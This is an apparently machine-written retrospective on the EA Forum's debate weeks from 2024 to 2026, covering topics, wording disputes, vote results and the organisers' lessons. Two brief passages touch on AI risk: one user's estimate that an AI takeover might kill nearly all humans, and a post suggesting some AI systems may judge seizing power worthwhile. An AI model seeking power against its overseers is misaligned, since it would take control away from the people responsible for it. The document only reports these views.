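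Tremlett also doubted that research would change many minds. The public would care about AI systems that seemed obviously conscious even without research, and a complicated paper would not start a popular movement for systems that didn't. Saad replied that philosophy of mind had made more progress than outsiders could see, and that very little of the field's work had addressed questions useful for AI welfare.

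The day after the event, the user Ebenezer Dukakis proposed removing everything people have written about consciousness from a model's training data, then seeing whether it still claims to have experiences. He acknowledged that the test was flawed, since a model might work out how to talk about experience from the remaining text, or might have experiences but lack the words for them. He added that reading about experience might be what gives a model experiences.

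In *The stakes of AI moral status*, Carlsmith later argued for taking the possibility of AI suffering seriously despite such doubts. He appealed to the scale of what could go wrong, historical parallels, and philosophical argument.

### Later versions of the arguments

Work since the debate has made the simple form of the deferral argument harder to accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. It predicts hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession and lists the treatment of digital beings among the challenges. If this is right, there may be much less time to reflect than Stein-Perlman assumed, although AI systems would also be able to think faster.

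*Futures with Digital Minds* (Saad, 2025) reported a survey of experts, many of whom expected a fast takeoff, in which the combined welfare capacity of digital minds could match that of billions of humans within a decade of the first digital mind's creation. Respondents disagreed about whether those minds' lives would be good or bad overall. The survey may have attracted too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important, so it is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

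A later Forum post restated and qualified the case for waiting. Its author thought that a long period of wise reflection, after which people would settle their values, might make most early work on AI welfare unnecessary. But that period might never come, because someone could lock in their values first, or many groups could pursue different values without ever agreeing. The author considered both outcomes likely enough that the chance of a good reflection made early work only a few times less valuable.

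The author used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the remaining case for waiting. Suppose the future is worth 100 after good reflection and 5 without it. Making the poorer future 1% better adds at most 0.05, while moving one percentage point of probability from the poorer future to the better one adds 0.95, at least 19 times as much. The comparison changes if the poorer future has so much suffering that it is worth less than nothing, because preventing that could be very valuable. The author recommended building the AI welfare field now and adopting modest policies, such as letting AI systems leave conversations, while leaving most of the hard philosophy until advanced AI can help.

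The same post developed the link with safety, arguing that some AI systems might be close to the point where trying to seize power seems worthwhile to them. If people learned what those systems wanted and could provide it with few resources, the systems would have less to gain from the attempt. The interview *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness* (Rodriguez, 2026) covers a related possibility, that developers could shape AI systems' drives to match human aims and so avoid the inner conflict of a human servant. This would ease the problem Caviola described, though not for people who object to creating willing servants at all.

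Reliable figures for spending on AI welfare are scarce. The later Forum post gives only a guess that the field receives perhaps 50 to 100 times less than AI safety. That would be 1% to 2% of AI safety spending, so AI welfare spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 5 to reach the share Fish proposed.

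## What did the organisers learn, and what did they change?

Tremlett ended the retrospective with recommendations for the next debate week, several of them borrowed from users and colleagues:

- The next statement should be either unambiguous and empirical, or clear and based on values. He leaned towards an empirical one, because effective altruists would probably turn a question of values into an empirical one anyway. Users should comment on the wording before he fixed it.
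- The debate slider needed a redesign so that it could show hundreds of votes at once.
- The team should drop or reform the most influential posts list.
- Voters should be able to explain themselves in about the length of a tweet, in a speech bubble over their icon, and to message people who disagreed with them.
- A less niche topic might attract more people.
- Users wanted something to share on social media, such as a graphic showing how popular their opinion was.

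Nathan Young had also suggested letting people add their own sliders to posts and vote on the next question. Users discussed how often to hold debate weeks, and one every six to eight weeks seemed a good start.

The Forum never reached that pace. By the end of March 2026 Tremlett had run three more debate weeks.

| Debate week | What users voted on | Comments on the main thread |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Whether AI welfare should be an EA priority | 24 |
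| October 2024 | Whether an extra $100 million would do more good in animal welfare than in global health | About 379 |
| March 2025 | Whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive | About 175 |
| March 2026 | Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) that goes well for humans will go well for animals | 85 |

A member of the Forum team later said that a debate week took around a month to plan, which made it hard to hold one on current events. In 2025, for example, the team member at one point expected the cuts to USAID, the American aid agency, to be reversed. A reversal after the team had chosen the cuts as a topic might have made posts written in advance useless.

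### October 2024: a precise question on a familiar topic

Tremlett acknowledged that the July statement had been a bit too vague, so for the week of 7 to 13 October he asked voters to decide which of two causes would make better use of an extra $100 million. They no longer needed to know how the movement divided its money or how much 5% of it was.

He chose that amount so that users could consider projects as large as a major foundation's. For comparison, he noted that the Against Malaria Foundation had raised $627 million since 2005, and that donors gave an estimated $91 million a year to farmed animal advocacy in the United States. An extra $100 million could more than double that annual total. He listed diminishing returns among the questions for authors to address. He also fixed an omission that finm had pointed out in July by telling voters to imagine a trust that could spend the money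 at once or over any period.

The banner now showed votes as a histogram, which anyone could reveal before voting. Voters could attach a comment that appeared when someone hovered over their icon. The site also posted these comments to the discussion thread, where other users could reply. The votes were still too crowded on the display. According to the EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* page, the distribution was "getting a bit squashed", so the team made the columns expandable partway through the week.

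This time the team published the individual votes and their average. The 564 votes averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree), so voters on the whole favoured animal welfare. The 146 voters who left a comment (about 26%) averaged 0.72, which implies about 0.70 for the other 418, so commenters were not much more favourable to animal welfare than the rest. The published data give one position per voter, so they don't show whether the week changed anyone's mind.

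The more familiar topic did not bring in noticeably more voters than July's poll, which had drawn 558. Comments on the main thread rose from 24 to about 379. Much of this rise came from the new feature, which automatically added vote comments to the thread. Without those 146, about 233 remain, nearly ten times July's total, but some of these were replies to vote comments, and July's voters couldn't attach comments to their votes. The topic also differed, since many users had argued about animals and global health before, but few had a settled opinion on AI welfare. The figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the topic and how much to the feature.

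The result was also more lopsided than the organisers wanted. On the second day, Howard (2024) used *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against* to ask users to argue against their own votes. He said the new wording was meant to resist nitpicks better than July's, and suggested it might have made opinion look more polarised. He had voted strongly for animal welfare himself, but only because it currently seemed the better use of some additional money. He did not mean that it would always be more effective. A precise question about the next $100 million can therefore put people with modest and extreme views of a cause at the same end of the line.

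Another possible reason was that people in animal welfare felt short of money and so had more incentive to make their case than people in global health, as weeatquince (2024) argued in *weeatquince's Quick takes*. weeatquince added that this shortage was itself relevant to the question.

One user wanted the debates to ask how 100 flexible young graduates should divide themselves among different kinds of work, rather than how to divide money between causes. The user argued that if someone gave $50 million to animal charities, Open Philanthropy might cut its own spending on them by almost as much, so the total would barely change.

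### 2025: extinction and home-made polls

For the next debate, from 17 to 23 March 2025, Tremlett went back to choosing an unfamiliar topic. Users voted on whether it was better, "on the margin", to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of the futures in which we survive. He explained in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) that "on the margin" meant asking where the next talented person or funder with no prior preference would do the most good.

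He added a symposium, which was a live written debate in the comments of a post, and invited the philosopher Will MacAskill to take part alongside other experts. He praised the symposium's conversations in *Best of*, a selection of posts and discussions from the week.

The announcement came 13 days before the event, and users soon found problems with the word "extinction". The statement referred to "our" extinction, and Tremlett defined "our" to cover all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that an AI takeover had perhaps a one in three chance of killing basically all humans, so his vote depended on whether a takeover that left people alive counted as extinction. Another commenter, Dan_Keys, pointed out that preventing a takeover might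 be the best way both to avoid extinction and to improve the future, in which case both sides of the statement's comparison would involve the same work.

Tremlett considered a new wording from Dan_Keys but kept his own, as he had in July. This time one reason was that people might already be writing essays that relied on his wording. Announcing a statement early gave users time to find its faults, but it also meant that authors could start writing before those faults were fixed.

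A user named jackva, who advised wealthy donors from outside effective altruism, objected to holding the debate at all. Jackva argued that few projects clearly served one of the two aims and not the other, so an answer would change few decisions. Jackva also argued that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other benefits could make the movement look out of touch and lose allies. Jackva thought that people took a banner on the Forum as a sign of effective altruists' priorities, and that critics often quoted the site.

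Tremlett replied that he ran debate weeks to make people within the movement examine their assumptions, not to reach outsiders. He had chosen this question because users would not have ready-made answers to it. He thought the answer could matter to someone choosing a career or a project to fund within AI safety, which covers many different problems. He doubted that hostile journalists distinguished the staff's banner from a user's post. But he accepted that someone who heard about the event from a friend might conclude that the movement now cared about its topic. Neither of them had evidence about how outsiders reacted, and jackva attributed the disagreement to different intuitions about the trade-off.

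The following month the team took up Young's suggestion about sliders. *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (Tremlett and Cheng, 2026) lists polls with debate sliders among the features the team introduced in 2025. To encourage people to use them, the Forum held a DIY Debate Week from 28 April to 4 May. The EA Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025) page lists eight posts with polls, one of them by Tremlett, with 191 comments in total. Most of the posts were about the community's own affairs. Users asked whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes, whether critics should give organisations advance notice, and whether some of the movement's leaders should be elected. The karma post received the most comments, 43, while a poll on whether liability or regulation was the better response to AI risk received none.

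### 2026: users choose the question

The team took longer to act on Young's other suggestion. It had promised to let users choose a debate topic if the fund for its donation election, the Forum's annual vote on how to divide money among charities, raised enough. The fund raised $15,000, and Tremlett asked for proposals in January in *Propose a debate topic* (2026).

Having run three debate weeks, he advised the proposers to look for a topic on which the average reader has no knee-jerk opinion, and to write a statement that would divide the Forum's users. He had enjoyed the October debate but thought it had come close to "too much agreement", which had probably left less room for valuable discussion and changes of mind. He added that the proposer should ideally consider the subject important but have no strong opinion on it, because it is very hard not to frame a debate in a leading way.

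This advice differs from the lessons of 2024, which were mostly about clear wording and high participation. The retrospective had recommended a less niche topic, but many readers have already made up their minds about popular topics, as October's lopsided vote had shown. Organisers can still learn what users think from such a vote, but Tremlett wanted debates that would change users' thinking. He still wanted precise wording, and told users that they could work out the exact terms together once a topic had won.

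Tremlett put ten proposals to a vote that closed on 2 February. The most popular proposal in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (2026) was that countering democratic backsliding, the erosion of democratic institutions, had become more urgent than traditional concerns about the long-term future. It has 59 karma, although users could keep upvoting after the count. The second, with 36, was that policy or institutional work on AI safety was currently more effective than technical work. The third, with 28, was whether a world where AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings. He had submitted that one himself, based on a comment by a user named Kevin Xia.

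The third-placed topic won because CEA vetoed the top two. Tremlett had warned voters that CEA might veto a topic for legal or practical reasons, though he had thought this very unlikely. He had also warned specifically about the topic of democratic backsliding, because the Forum restricts and closely moderates political discussion, but had given no such warning about the runner-up. After the vote he wrote, in *All of Toby Tremlett's Comments + Replies*, that he could not name a winner until the team had checked the topics against the Forum's policy on political discussion. He announced the vetoes on 2 March in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026), without giving reasons, and said he probably could not answer questions about them.

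A user, Andrew Roxby, pointed out that the policy said the Forum would not prohibit content for being political. He thought that silently vetoing users' favourite topics could damage the movement's norms of discussion and the assumption of good faith. The Forum's staff replied that the decision frustrated them too but was not arbitrary, and that they hoped to run one of the vetoed debates later in the year. Without the reasons, users could not tell whether the problem was the subject, the moderation it would need, or some legal limit on what CEA could host. They could still discuss either topic in ordinary posts.

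### AGI and animals

Tremlett then asked users to help him refine the remaining topic, as the retrospective had recommended. EdoArad, whose suggestion had led to the slider inside posts, liked statements that were not too tightly defined, because people could discuss the version that mattered most to them. However, they might misunderstand each other, and the votes would be harder to interpret. Tremlett agreed but thought some ambiguities were more worth discussing than others. He gave "What is AGI" as an example of a "rabbit-hole" that was not very interesting or relevant to action.

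Tremlett's first version of the statement was that if AGI goes well for humans, it will "probably" go well for animals. In *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* he defined "probably" as 70%. A commenter objected that this left the slider's intermediate positions without meaning, because someone who put the chance at 60% should simply disagree and someone who put it at 80% should simply agree. Leo had raised much the same problem about the 5% threshold in July 2024. The commenter suggested a scale from 0% to 100%. Tremlett instead removed "probably", which required less programming, so that weaker agreement would more naturally show uncertainty.

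By the time the debate opened on 23 March, he had decided not to define AGI after all. In the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), he explained that the likely cruxes included what AGI was and how much it would change the world. He left "goes well" undefined for the same reason. It could mean that humans stay in control of AI tools, or that kinder machines replace humans. Voters could interpret the statement as they chose, and he asked them to explain their interpretation in the comments attached to their votes.

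This was a departure from the retrospective's call for an unambiguous statement, although vote comments made it less costly than it would have been in July 2024. The comments show how far the readings diverged:

- Jim Buhler voted 0% to express confidence that nobody should believe AGI would go well for animals. He did not think people should believe the opposite either.
- Tristan Katz used the slider for a probability and put the chance of a good outcome at 20%. He hoped nobody would read the results as effective altruists endorsing the gamble.
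- Peter Wildeford chose a position near the middle as a hedge between two questions. One was whether the causes of a good outcome for humans would also help animals, and the other was what would probably happen to animals in a world where humans did well, for whatever reason.
- MichaelDickens, apparently still going by the 70% definition, wondered whether his own estimate of 70% meant that he should vote exactly in the middle.

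Tremlett's own answer also depended on how AGI was defined. If AGI only made the economy more productive, he expected conditions for animals to get worse for a while and then better. If it became an uncontrollable "machine god", he gave his expectations no weight and his vote was 0%.

The final vote was split, much closer to the division Tremlett had wanted than October's average of 0.70. Steven Rouk, a user who commented on the chart, saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side, clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", and a large gap around "mostly agree". Some of the division may have come from the wording, since voters had answered different questions.

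Users wrote 18 posts for the week, ten fewer than in July 2024. In *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, Tremlett (2026) scheduled two hours for another live written debate, which drew 31 comments.

*Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week* openly presented one person's five favourite posts, in no particular order, instead of a ranking like the most influential posts list. They included an argument that AGI might not solve the problems of growing meat from cells, a defence of a 30% chance that wild animals would benefit, and a list of things people could do to improve the odds. This approach avoided the old list's odd scores but could not show which posts had changed readers' minds.

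### New goals for the Forum

The Forum's next big themed event, a week on cluelessness in August 2026, had no statement to vote on. Cluelessness is the problem that people may be unable to tell whether their actions do more good than harm once all the distant consequences count. The Forum offered cash prizes for essays, and *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced up to $2,000 for the best comments. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reported 76 essays, far more than the number of posts for either AI-themed debate, though the prizes make the comparison unfair. Tremlett later posted a poll asking readers whether the essays had changed their minds, whereas in July 2024 he had tried to infer changes of mind from the movement of icons.

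By then Tremlett was also judging the Forum by different measures. In 2024 he had hoped that a debate week would bring in new users and more hours on the site. In comments on the Forum in late 2026, he agreed with a critic that the site had focused slightly too much on growth. He proposed tracking the share of people in effective altruist jobs who visited at least monthly, the number of words users wrote in comments, and, probably through surveys, when posts changed a donation or career decision. The team had shrunk to him and one developer. He cancelled that year's donation election, leaving more room to discuss how the movement should spend its money, and planned another debate week for the week of 30 November.
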